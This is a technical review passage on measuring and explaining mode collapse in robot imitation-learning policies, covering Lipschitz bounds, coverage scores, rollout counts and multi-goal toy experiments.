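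It is therefore surprising that Zhao and colleagues reported a drop in success from 35.3% to 2% when they trained on human demonstrations without the encoder. Kang could not reproduce this drop. Over ten pairs of training runs with the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). The encoder may still help or harm modestly, but the reported 33-point difference is well outside this interval.

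### From noise to actions

In a flow policy, a network outputs a velocity at each point on the way from noise to action. Training draws a noise vector, pairs it with a demonstrated action, picks a point on the straight line between them, and fits the network to the velocity along that line. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the velocities. Diffusion policies remove noise step by step instead, and many can also run without adding randomness along the way.

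The whole procedure is then a function G that gives one action for each noise vector u. Some noise vectors lead to a left pass and others to a right pass, and the probability of each mode is the probability of drawing a noise vector that leads to it. The set-up does not fix the number of modes, but that number is limited by how abruptly G can switch between them.

The *Lipschitz constant* L of G is the smallest number such that, for any two noise vectors u and v, the distance between the actions G(u) and G(v) is at most L times the distance between u and v. Let Δ be the smallest distance between actions in different modes. If u leads to a left pass and v to a right pass, their actions are at least Δ apart, so u and v must be at least Δ/L apart. The noise vectors in the gap produce neither a left nor a right pass.

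To turn this gap into a limit on the number of modes, Datres and colleagues use a known property of Gaussian noise. Enlarging a region of probability p by a distance r in every direction raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They enlarge the noise region of every mode by Δ/(2L). The enlarged regions still don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If N modes each have a probability above τ, then

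N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + Δ/(2L)) ≤ 1.

From this they derive a simpler bound:

N ≤ 1 + ⌊ [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] × L/Δ ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At τ = 0.1 the factor in square brackets is about 33.6. If L/Δ is 0.1, the bound is 1 + ⌊3.36⌋, so at most 4 modes can each have a probability above 10%.

The simplification gives away a lot. With τ = 0.1, the two inequalities allow these numbers of modes:

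| L/Δ | Simplified bound | Inequality before simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 2 |
| 1 | 34 | 4 |
| 2 | 68 | 6 |

Because probabilities sum to 1, at most nine modes can each have a probability above 10%, so the simplified bound adds no further restriction once L/Δ reaches about 0.24. The earlier inequality allows only one such mode until L/Δ reaches about 0.39, so a policy with L/Δ = 0.1 cannot give two modes 10% each.

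### The price of covering both sides

A policy that covers several modes with a finite L must produce some actions that lie between them. For two equally likely modes, the same property of Gaussian noise implies that the share of invalid actions is at least 2Φ(Δ/(2L)) − 1. This lower bound is 38% when L equals Δ, 4% when L is 10Δ, and 1% when L is 40Δ.

Datres and colleagues prove a general version. If B is the probability of an action outside every mode, then

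L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where φ is the standard normal density. With τ = 0.1 and at most 1% invalid actions, L must be at least 8.8Δ for two modes and 26Δ for four. The figure for two modes is lower than 40Δ partly because this version permits unequal shares, which let the gap sit where noise is rarer. In their toy experiments, policies with a lower measured L/Δ did produce more invalid routes.

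Copying the expert's distribution exactly can require a far larger L. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that a target made of two equally likely bell curves, each with standard deviation σ and with peaks a distance d apart, requires

L ≥ σ exp(d²/(8σ²)).

With peaks at −1 and +1, L must be at least 3.7 for σ = 0.5 and at least 745 for σ = 0.25. The minimum L grows quickly as σ shrinks because an exact copy must also reproduce how rarely the expert steers between the peaks. Limiting L is a common way to stabilise the training of generative models, so stability and coverage can conflict.

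A diffusion model can reach a large L even if none of its steps is steep. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models fitted separated modes while the network's Lipschitz constant stayed fairly small. The constant for the whole procedure can be as large as the product of the constants for its steps, so ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 can together stretch them by a factor of about 58. The bounds of Datres and colleagues still apply to the procedure as a whole.

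The network still has to learn where to separate the modes. In a flow policy, a path from noise at +1 to a left pass at −1 and a path from noise at −1 to a right pass at +1 meet at zero halfway through. Their velocities there are −2 and +2, and the network's best single prediction is the average, 0. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching* treats such crossings as a cause of lost modes and adds extra coordinates to keep the paths apart. Without these coordinates, later steps have to move points on either side of zero away from it. For very narrow modes at −1 and +1, the ideal prediction of the final action from an intermediate point x at time t is tanh(tx/(1 − t)²). Its slope at x = 0 rises from 2 at t = 0.5 to 90 at t = 0.9. A network that learns too gentle a slope can leave actions between the modes or let a small bias carry nearly all of them to one side.

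The Lipschitz bound can't predict whether a trained policy will cover every mode. As Datres and colleagues acknowledge, a large enough L is necessary for coverage but not sufficient, since the function may be steep in the wrong places. It is also hard to use as a test of a trained policy, because comparing sampled noise vectors gives only a lower bound on L, and ruling out a given number of modes requires an upper bound. Even when a policy class can represent all the expert's modes, training can still lose some of them, as happened with most of the diffusion policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in the standard way.

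## How coverage is measured and how many trials it takes

The only direct check for lost modes is to run the trained policy and count what it does. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a start from which every demonstrated mode is feasible and none is easier than the others.
2. Run the policy from that start many times, with fresh random noise each time.
3. Label each rollout by the mode it attempted.
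4. Compare the frequencies with the expert's.

Zhang and colleagues work this way, running 50 rollouts of each trained policy on their block-turning task and 15 or 20 on the others. The starting point matters because a policy that always goes left from a point nearer the left-hand gap may just be taking the shorter route. For the comparison in step 4, Zhang and colleagues use an even split, although their block-turning demonstrations split 43% to 57%. This is reasonable because they paired demonstrations with mirror images in every training batch, so the policy in effect learned from balanced data.

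### The scores

The simplest score is the number of modes reached. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, called this "reachability" and counted how many of four goals a policy reached. Two of their methods earned similar average rewards during training but differed in reachability, so average reward did not show how many goals a policy reached. The count can only go up with more rollouts, so a policy that reaches a mode once in 500 runs will eventually get full credit for it. Datres and colleagues therefore also define a mode as represented only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

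*Entropy* measures how evenly the rollouts spread over the modes. If qᵢ is the share of rollouts that attempt mode i, the entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

The entropy of the distribution of modes across rollouts is 0 when every rollout uses the same mode and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K modes are equally common. For four modes the maximum is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Dividing the entropy by ln K gives a score from 0 to 1.

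*Total variation distance*, ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|, compares the learner's share of rollouts in each mode, qᵢ, with the expert's share, pᵢ. It is the smallest fraction of the learner's rollouts that would have to switch modes to match the expert. If the expert uses K modes equally often, a policy that collapses to one of them scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two modes and 0.75 for four. Distances from tasks with different numbers of modes are therefore not directly comparable.

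The scores can rank policies differently. For a balanced expert with four modes:

| Learner's shares | Modes reached | Entropy (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The learner that has lost a mode scores better on both entropy and total variation than the one that uses all four unevenly. The number of modes reached is more informative when a route might be blocked, while total variation is more informative when the policy has to stand in for a population of drivers.

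Entropy also doesn't depend on which mode has which share. An expert who goes left 70% of the time and a learner who goes left 30% of the time have the same entropy, but the total variation between them is 0.4.

### Variety that comes from the start

A deterministic policy can score well on entropy if its rollouts begin in different places. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, address this in D3IL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations. They compute the entropy separately for each starting state and then average:

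H(mode | start) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ H(q(· | s)),

where S is the number of starts. The deterministic policy now scores 0. Most of the D3IL tasks use 60 starts with 18 or 20 rollouts from each.

A high coverage score from a fixed start doesn't prove state-level variety. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) constructs a policy that must get past a round obstacle and outputs a single narrow bell curve over actions in every state. Near the start, the curve's centre points away from the middle line, so small random deviations grow. Across 128 rollouts from the same point, the policy took both routes around the obstacle, so its trajectories vary even though its action distribution has only one peak in each state.

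### How many rollouts

A policy that uses a mode with probability p will miss it in n independent rollouts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing the mode at least once with 95% probability therefore takes at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) rollouts, which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Share of the mode | Missed in 15 rollouts | Missed in 50 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
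| 25% | 1% | under 0.1% | 11 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 74% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 86% | 61% | 299 |

Seeing every mode takes more rollouts than seeing a particular one. Even a policy that chooses all its modes equally often needs 16 rollouts for a 95% chance of showing all four of its modes, or 90 rollouts if it has sixteen. In 20 rollouts, a typical number on a real robot, the sixteen-mode policy would show about 12 of its modes on average.

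When a mode never appears in the trials, it is useful to estimate how common it could still be. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists 95% Wilson intervals (a standard confidence interval for proportions) for ten trials. For zero out of ten, the upper limit on the true rate is 28%. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 20% for zero out of 15 and 7% for zero out of 50.

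Bootstrap intervals cannot show this uncertainty because they come from resampling the observed rollouts, which never produces a mode that is absent from the data. Saied and colleagues acknowledge this limit when comparing a flow policy with a simpler policy derived from it. In one kitchen scene, the flow policy moved a piece of chicken first in 2 of 32 rollouts, and the simpler one never did. But a policy that moved the chicken first 1 time in 16 would still have a 13% chance of never doing so in 32 rollouts.

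Estimating a mode's share takes more rollouts than detecting it. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the 95% margin for a success rate near 50% at about ±30 percentage points with ten trials and ±10 with a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to mode shares. According to a review, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 rollouts per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, and warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Even with 200 rollouts, there is a 13% chance of missing a mode with a 1% share.

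Small samples also bias the scores, because chance alone makes the observed shares uneven. A perfectly balanced policy with four modes has an average total variation of 0.18 over 15 rollouts and 0.15 over 20, so scores in that range on the smaller tests of Zhang and colleagues are no evidence of imbalance. Entropy can be biased just as much. The hardest sorting task in D3IL has 20 possible orders and 20 rollouts per start, so a perfectly balanced policy would average an entropy of about 0.82 on the 0-to-1 scale. A fair benchmark is the score a balanced policy would get with the same number of rollouts, which is easy to simulate.

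### Why each training run needs its own score

Suppose ten training runs use the same balanced demonstrations and differ only in their random seed. Five produce a policy that always goes left, and five produce one that always goes right. With 50 rollouts each, the pooled count is 250 left and 250 right. The pooled entropy is at its maximum and the total variation is 0, although all ten policies have collapsed. Scored separately, each policy has an entropy of 0 and a total variation of 0.5.

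This can easily happen in practice. On the block-turning task, eight of the ten standard policies that Zhang and colleagues trained used only one direction in all 50 rollouts, and the preferred direction varied between runs. Averaging the shares before scoring causes a milder version of the problem. On a four-mode task in which a robot turns a QR code, the standard policies had an average total variation of 0.49 when scored one at a time, but applying the formula to their average shares gives only 0.43.

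Pooling different starts inflates entropy in the same way. In both cases, pooled entropy exceeds the average of the separate entropies by the mutual information between the mode and the group (the training run or the start). For the ten collapsed runs, this excess accounts for the entire pooled entropy of 0.69 nats.

Averaging scores over runs can mislead, even when each score is correct. In tests by Datres and colleagues, one method averaged 0.67 for success, coverage and scaled entropy over three runs on a task with four modes. At least one run failed completely, so probably two runs were nearly perfect and one scored zero, rather than all three losing some modes. Listing each run's scores separately avoids this ambiguity.

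More rollouts per policy also can't make up for too few training runs. The 500 rollouts above come from ten training runs, so they provide only ten independent observations of the training method. If all ten runs collapse, the 95% Wilson interval for the method's collapse rate is 72% to 100%. With only three runs, all of which collapse, it is 44% to 100%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has a related problem in evaluation. Each job depends on the state in which earlier jobs left the workspace, so the analysis must use whole evaluation runs as its unit or account for the dependence.

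### Attempts and successes

Suppose a policy attempts each side of the obstacle in 50 of 100 rollouts. It succeeds all 50 times on the left but only 10 times on the right. Counting only the successes would suggest that the policy chooses the left more often, when it actually chooses both sides equally and handles the right badly. More training on right-hand passes might fix this, but a method that makes the policy attempt the right more often would cause more crashes.

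Papers differ on whether to count failed rollouts. Zhang and colleagues label every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Datres and colleagues count only successful rollouts, and set coverage and entropy to zero if there are none. Their scores should still be reported with a success rate, because a policy can cover most modes and still fail often. On two tasks with sixteen modes, their generative policies covered at least 94% of the modes on average but succeeded in only 34% to 52% of rollouts.

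Zero entropy is not evidence of collapse when a policy never succeeds. Several methods that Jia and colleagues tested had zero success and zero entropy on the hardest tasks, and we can't tell from those figures whether a policy kept to one mode or failed at all of them. Counting only successes can also leave too little data. Saied and colleagues compared two policies that succeeded in 12 and 13 of 192 attempts, so they measured variety over all attempts.

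If a rollout's label depends only on whether the vehicle is left or right of the centre line when it reaches the obstacle, a policy that averages the two routes can appear to cover both. It drives into the obstacle every time, but slight noise puts about half of the crashes on each side of the line. The labels therefore need a category for rollouts that follow no recognisable mode.

Recording both the mode attempted and the outcome can change how a result looks. On the QR-code task, Zhang and colleagues' modified training method recovered a mode that the standard policies never used, but overall success fell from 87% to 73%. They attribute the drop mainly to the recovered mode, which succeeded in 40% of attempts. Their percentages imply 45 rollouts per method, with failures rising from 6 to 12. The recovered mode accounts for only three of the 12 failures. Another mode went from one failure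 in three attempts to five in twelve, so much of the drop came from using an already unreliable mode more often. The 40% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from five attempts, which give a Wilson interval of about 12% to 77%.

### When the modes have no labels

A simple event can sometimes serve as a label. Saied and colleagues recorded which object the robot moved first, counting an object as moved once it had been more than 5 cm from its starting place for three consecutive time steps. When they repeated the analysis with thresholds of 3 cm and 8 cm, the policies still differed in which object they moved first, but the order assigned to one successful rollout changed.

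Another option is to match each generated action chunk to the most similar one in the demonstrations and count how many different demonstrated chunks are matched. Zhang and colleagues did this for 256 noise samples in the block-turning task. The ideal procedure computed from the expert's actions matched 174 different chunks, while the trained standard policies matched 2.6 on average. A count this low is strong evidence of collapse, but a high count is weaker evidence of coverage because the matched chunks could all be slight variations of one mode. Clustering the demonstrated chunks first, as Datres and colleagues do to estimate how many modes a dataset contains, can help distinguish these cases.

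Measures of spread can be computed without first defining the modes. *Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026) uses two. One estimates the entropy of visited states from the distances between neighbouring states, and the other averages the distance between pairs of paths with the same endpoint. A higher score on either doesn't always mean better coverage. Jitter increases the first without adding a mode, and the second can be higher for a policy that misses modes. If four parallel routes are spaced 2 metres apart, two random rollouts of a policy that uses all four equally are 2.5 metres apart on average, but the average is 3 metres for a policy that splits its rollouts equally between the two outer routes.

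Measuring the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's avoids this problem, because a missing mode increases the distance. Saied and colleagues project two sets of action chunks onto many lines and average how far the projected values must move for the sets to match. Two finite samples differ even when they come from the same distribution, so Saied and colleagues also estimate how large the distance would be in that case. The method needs many reference actions for the same observation. They could sample as many as they wanted from another policy, which served as their reference, but human demonstrations seldom provide enough.

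## Experiments in multi-goal toy environments

Toy environments, which researchers build themselves, make it much easier to label rollouts, choose a fair starting point and find out what else the expert might have done. The usual choice is a plane on which a single point can move in any direction. The point starts at or near the centre, with several goals at equal distances around it. Each goal is one behaviour mode, so a rollout's label is the goal it reaches. The goals are also equally valuable, so the task does not favour any goal over the others.

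### From reinforcement learning to imitation

The design comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to check whether a policy trained on reward can learn more than one good action in the same state. Liu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, use a version that penalises distance to the nearest goal and gives a bonus for reaching any goal. They credit the environment to a 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues on energy-based policies. In such a policy, an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, so four equally good directions from the centre should be equally likely.

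Liu, Yang and Chen compared a flow policy with a Gaussian policy, which outputs a single bell curve. Starting from the centre, the flow policy headed for different goals and received a reward of −11.9, while the Gaussian policy barely moved and received −41.8. The flow policy also did better from two other starting points that are balanced between goals.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, in which updates towards opposite goals cancel out. A narrow bell curve aimed at any one goal would earn as much as a policy that uses all of them, contrary to their further claim that having several modes directly increases the reward. The Gaussian policy did badly because it wasn't aimed at any one goal. One likely reason is that the best single action changes abruptly at the centre, from "go left" just to the left of it to "go right" just to the right. A network that makes this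 change gradually will output almost no movement at the centre.

To test imitation in the environment, researchers train an expert on the known reward, record its rollouts and give the learner only the recordings. They then use the reward to score the learner.

### A return that hides lost goals

Lee and colleagues placed four attractors and four repulsors around the centre. Moving closer to an attractor earned a positive reward, and moving closer to a repulsor earned a negative one. A trained expert supplied 300 demonstrations. That would be 75 per attractor if the expert used all four equally, but Lee and colleagues don't mention any step to ensure this.

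Lee and colleagues trained two adversarial learners, each with a mixture of Gaussians as its policy. One was GAIL with its usual entropy bonus, and the other was their own method, which uses Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, for the bonus. In every training iteration, each learner ran 500 episodes, and they recorded its average return and the number of goals it reached. The two learners' returns rose together. By the end of training, the Tsallis learner reached every goal, but GAIL with the same number of Gaussians did not, because the centres of several Gaussians had moved to the same place.

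Mode collapse could not be detected from the return because all the attractors give the same reward. A collapsed policy may even get a higher return if it has learned its one route especially well.

If the count of goals covers all 500 episodes, a goal that the policy reaches only once gets full credit. The goals that GAIL missed must therefore have been very rare in its rollouts, so the collapse was real. The Tsallis learner's full score doesn't show that it reached the four goals about equally often.

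### How the Tsallis bonus separates the curves

For a policy π in state s, the bonus is

W = ½ [1 − ∫ π(a|s)² da].

The integral is large when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions, so a more spread-out policy earns a larger bonus. For a mixture of bell curves with weights wᵢ, means μᵢ and covariances Σᵢ, the integral has an exact formula. Squaring the mixture gives one term for every pair of curves, and the product of two bell curves integrates to another bell-curve value:

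W = ½ [1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ)].

Here N(x; m, S) is the density at x of a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S. Overlapping pairs of curves add more to the sum, which lowers the bonus.

Take two equally weighted curves in one dimension, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their variances add up to 0.5, and the corresponding density at distance zero is 1/√π, or 0.564. Each of the four pairs has weight ¼. The two pairs that match a curve with itself always contribute fully, while the other two shrink as the distance d between the means grows. The bonus is therefore

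W(d) = ½ [1 − 0.282 (1 + exp(−d²))].

| Distance between the means | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.36 |

The entropy bonus levels off once the curves no longer overlap, although Lee and colleagues describe the entropy as proportional to the distance between the means. This is convenient because the bonus then stops pushing the curves apart. The push is also zero when the means coincide exactly, and it is strongest at a distance of about 0.7. Two identical curves therefore stay together until something else, such as noise in training, moves one of them slightly.

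The bonus does not depend on where the goals are. One bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gets the same bonus, 0.36, as two separate curves half as wide. So the classifier has to favour the two separate curves by giving a low reward to the actions between goals that the wide curve would produce.

Ordinary entropy has the same property. Separating two equal curves raises it by log 2, and so does doubling the width of a single curve. In principle, then, GAIL's entropy bonus should also keep the curves apart. But the ordinary entropy of a mixture has no exact formula, so Lee and colleagues approximated it for GAIL by adding −α log π(a|s) to the reward of each sampled action, where α sets the strength of the bonus. They credit their own method's better coverage to its exact entropy formula, which penalises overlapping curves directly.

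The two learners also weighted the curves differently. GAIL used the standard *softmax*, which always leaves every curve some weight. The Tsallis learner used *sparsemax*, which subtracts a threshold from each curve's score and sets negative results to zero. With scores of 1, 0.8 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, and sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the bonus, but sparsemax is unlikely to remedy mode collapse by itself because it makes it easier to drop a curve.

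### Why the demonstrations should be balanced

Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler world with goals at (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −6). The point starts near the origin, with a random offset of standard deviation 0.1 in each direction, and moves at most 1 unit per step along each axis. An expert trained by reinforcement learning produced the demonstrations. Han, Kim and colleagues then adjusted the set so that exactly 25% of the trajectories reached each goal, since they regard reaching all four goals equally often as optimal.

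Balancing is also useful because a trained expert usually prefers some goals to others, even when they are equally good, since reinforcement learning can widen small chance differences. Suppose an expert goes to the four goals in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its runs. A learner that copies it perfectly has an entropy of 1.28 nats, below the maximum of 1.39, and a total variation distance of 0.2 from an even split. It would look slightly biased, and a learner that ignored the expert's preferences would look better.

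Comparing the learner with the expert's actual shares for each goal would correct the score, but the training data would still contain only a quarter as many demonstrations of the least popular goal as of the most popular one. If the learner did not cover the least popular goal, the cause could be the method or the shortage of examples. With balanced demonstrations, any strong preference for particular goals must come from the learner itself or from the way it trains.

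Some goals can have more training data than others even when each has the same number of trajectories. Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation both train on individual steps, so a route with twice as many steps has twice the influence. The effect is small here because the goals are equally far away, but researchers who balance longer and more varied tasks should check how many steps each behaviour contributes.

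Han and colleagues compared their method with an earlier adversarial one, RAIRL, which trains the policy to match the current estimate of the expert. That estimate can change a lot between updates. Their own method aims for a compromise between the estimate and the current policy, by minimising

η D(π ‖ estimated expert) + (1 − η) D(π ‖ current policy),

where D is a divergence and η falls from 1 to 0.1 during training. At η = 1 the policy moves all the way to the estimate, and at η = 0.1 the current policy has nine times the weight of the estimate. This method used the four goals more evenly than RAIRL, with a higher entropy of goal shares, which Han and colleagues plot without stating the values. The two methods use similar networks and the same family of divergences, so the result gives some support to the view that the training procedure causes much of the collapse in adversarial imitation.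 It is weak support, since it rests on one toy world and a difference of unstated size.

All the policies in this test were single Gaussians, so even a perfect score would show only trajectory-level coverage. Such a policy could take a random first step from the centre and then head for the nearest goal, which by symmetry would send 25% of the runs to each goal.

The Gaussian policy of Liu and colleagues stayed near the centre of a very similar environment. The two results are compatible, because a Gaussian policy can leave a balanced point if its actions there are random enough, or its starting positions scattered enough, to break the tie between goals.

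### Policies with a hidden behaviour code

A policy that receives a code at the start of each rollout can choose one goal and keep to it. Two adversarial methods from 2017 work this way: InfoGAIL, by Li, Song and Ermon, and a method by Hausman and colleagues. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes both as adding a term to GAIL that rewards mutual information between the code and the behaviour. A second network predicts the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy receives a higher reward when the prediction is correct.

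With three equally likely codes, the bonus is

log 3 + average of log Q(z),

where Q(z) is the probability that the guessing network gives to the true code. If the policy behaves identically under all three codes, the best possible guess is ⅓ for each, and the bonus is zero. If every code leads to recognisably different behaviour, the guess can be certain, and the bonus is log 3, or 1.10. A policy that collapses to one behaviour gives up this bonus.

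However, the three behaviours only have to be distinguishable, so a policy that always goes to the same goal along three slightly different curves can also score 1.10. Only the classifier can push the policy towards the goals it has missed, so the code doesn't remove the weakness in the adversarial loop.

Vahabpour and colleagues instead assign the codes by trial and error during behavioural cloning. For each demonstration, training repeats three steps:

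1. Run the policy's predictions with every code, or with a sample of codes if there are infinitely many.
2. Keep the code with the smallest squared error over the steps taken from that demonstration.
3. Change the policy to reduce the error for that code.

Suppose that at the obstacle from the earlier examples, code A initially steers at 0.1 and code B at −0.2. A demonstrated right turn of +1 is closer to A, with a squared error of 0.81 against 1.44 for B. A left turn of −1 is closer to B, with a squared error of 0.64 against 1.21 for A. A then trains only on right turns and B only on left turns, so neither ends up at the average. Vahabpour and colleagues point out that every step lowers the same loss, so training is guaranteed to converge. It may still converge to a poor solution, as the similar K-means clustering method can, with one code averaging two modes while two other codes share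 a third.

Vahabpour and colleagues tested this on a task from InfoGAIL, in which the expert moves around a plane in three distinct circles. The learner observes its last five positions, and random noise disturbs each movement by about 10%. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step scores between 0 and 1 depending on the distance from the intended circle. They assigned codes to circles in the way that gave the highest total score.

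| Policy | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 998 | 0.1 |
| Cloning with assigned codes | 992 | 1 |
| The same, combined with GAIL | 986 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 912 | 9 |
| InfoGAIL | 766 | 68 |

Because the best matching uses each circle once, a collapsed policy loses points for the circles it never follows. But the score also falls when a policy follows all three circles inaccurately. If the reported standard deviation of 68 covers rollouts from all three codes, InfoGAIL's score of 766 probably reflects error spread over all of them rather than one missing circle. Two perfect circles and a score of about 300 on the third would give the same average, but the standard deviation across rollouts would be about 330.

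The comparison also put InfoGAIL at a disadvantage. Vahabpour and colleagues first trained each adversarial policy by cloning. Their own policy received the codes that best fitted each demonstration, but InfoGAIL has no way of finding such codes, so its policy received random ones. Cloning with random codes teaches a policy to ignore the code, which InfoGAIL then had to undo during adversarial training.

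The same authors effectively ran the multi-goal test with a simulated four-legged body, which the expert walks in six directions. Cloning with assigned codes scored 1,073, close to the expert's 1,032, and adding GAIL gave 1,023. InfoGAIL scored −15 and Wang and colleagues' method −573. In another test, the expert used a simulated robot arm to reach for targets throughout a cube. The entropy of the positions reached measures coverage more directly than the scores do. It was 2.18 nats for the expert, 2.05 for cloning with assigned codes, 0.85 for Wang and colleagues' method and 0.27 for InfoGAIL.

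GAIL still helped when the policy reached unfamiliar states. Vahabpour and colleagues switched the code mid-walk, a change that no demonstration contained. The cloned policy often fell on sharp turns, while the version combined with GAIL managed all six directions. A policy that can reproduce every mode from a fixed start may still be unable to switch between them.

### Up to sixteen routes from a single image

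Datres and colleagues designed four navigation tasks that test state-level variety more directly. The policy receives one small image of the starting position, obstacles and goals, and outputs all 60 steps of its route at once, so it can't take a random first step and then react to where it has landed. Because each task also has a fixed layout, varied routes have to come mainly from the policy's random input.

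The tasks differ in the number and arrangement of their modes:

- *Circle* has two curved routes around obstacles.
- *Sequential* has two left-or-right choices in a row, which make four routes.
- *Radial* has sixteen goals evenly spaced around the start, with an obstacle between each pair of neighbours.
- *Corridor* has one start and one end point, with fifteen obstacles that form sixteen corridors between them.

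Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, balanced across its routes. A rollout succeeds if it hits nothing, ends within 0.1 of a valid end point (the plane is 1 unit wide) and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration. The length condition excludes policies that hardly move. Datres and colleagues trained each policy three times and ran 200 rollouts at each of the last five checkpoints. The table gives success, then coverage, both as percentages. Coverage is the share of routes that at least one rollout completed.

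| Policy | Circle (2) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Hidden code, continuous | 96 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 47 / 94 | 48 / 100 |
| Hidden code, discrete | 57 / 60 | 67 / 67 | 52 / 94 | 52 / 99 |
| Flow | 94 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 44 / 98 | 49 / 99 |
| Diffusion | 100 / 100 | 89 / 100 | 41 / 95 | 44 / 97 |

The policy with a single prediction never succeeded, because it averaged the demonstrated routes. Datres and colleagues call this collapse and conclude that when the data contain several modes, a policy must cover them to succeed. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, that averaging the modes causes failure in these tasks. A policy that always followed the same one of the two curves in *Circle* would have succeeded every time, even though it missed the other mode.

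Whether averaging fails also depends on the layout. *Corridor* has fifteen evenly spaced obstacles, and the eighth blocks the middle. With sixteen obstacles and seventeen corridors, the average route would probably pass through the middle corridor, so the same policy would succeed in every run and look like a clear case of mode collapse.

On the two tasks with sixteen routes, a policy can cover nearly every route while succeeding in only about half of its rollouts. If it succeeds in 45% of rollouts and its successes are spread evenly over the routes, it has only a 0.3% chance of never completing a given route in 200 rollouts. The two hidden-code policies covered 94% of the routes on *Corridor*, missing about one on average, which is more than chance would explain if their successes were evenly spread. They may never have tried the missing corridor, or they may have tried it and always crashed.

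One possible explanation for the failures is that the corridors are too narrow for a policy that can't correct its course. The sixteen corridors share a plane 1 unit wide, so if they lie side by side, each can be at most 0.06 units wide on average, and the obstacles take up some of that. In *Radial*, sixteen goals on a ring inside the plane would be less than 0.2 units from their neighbours. A route that ends anywhere on such a ring is close enough to some goal, which suggests that most failures in *Radial* are collisions with obstacles.

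The flow policy also has trouble separating many modes. Datres and colleagues took noise vectors that lead to different routes and checked what the noise between them produces. Almost none of it gave invalid routes in *Circle* and *Sequential*, but 46% did in *Radial* and 55% in *Corridor*. This fits their theory that a policy whose output changes too gradually with its noise must produce actions between the modes. But the harder tasks also have less data for each route, about 62 demonstrations compared with 500 in *Circle*. Since the number of routes, the width of the gaps and the data per route all change together, the comparison can't show which matters most.

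Known modes also make it possible to follow how a policy loses them. In *Sequential*, the code needs log 4, or 1.39 nats, to identify the route exactly. Datres and colleagues trained the continuous hidden-code policy with different strengths β of the penalty on the code:

| β | Information about the route (nats) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.39 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 73% |
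| 0.04 | 0 | 0% |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.04 took the policy from near-perfect performance to complete failure. With an empty code, the policy has nothing to choose a route with, so it fails like the single-prediction policy. A very weak penalty can also reduce success. In *Circle*, success was 97% at β = 0.01 but only 77% at 0.001, although the code identified the route perfectly in training at the lower value. The weaker penalty probably let the training codes move away from the distribution that supplies codes at deployment.

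### How far a toy result reaches

A method that loses modes in a toy world will probably lose them in a harder task too, since the toy world has clear modes, no distracting inputs and plenty of data. Failures at exact ties are an exception. The Gaussian policy of Liu and colleagues stalled at points of perfect balance, but a real vehicle is seldom exactly midway between two equally good routes.

Success in these environments is harder to extend to other tasks, partly because the researcher decides in advance what counts as a mode. If the score counts only the goals reached, and the expert reaches each goal sometimes by a straight line and sometimes by an arc, a learner that drops all the arcs can still get a perfect score.

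Symmetry has a similar drawback. It gives the test a clear target, an even split, and ensures that nothing justifies preferring one goal. Outside toy worlds, however, one route is usually a little shorter or safer. A learner that favours it may be following the expert, improving on the expert or collapsing, and results from symmetric worlds do little to distinguish these cases.

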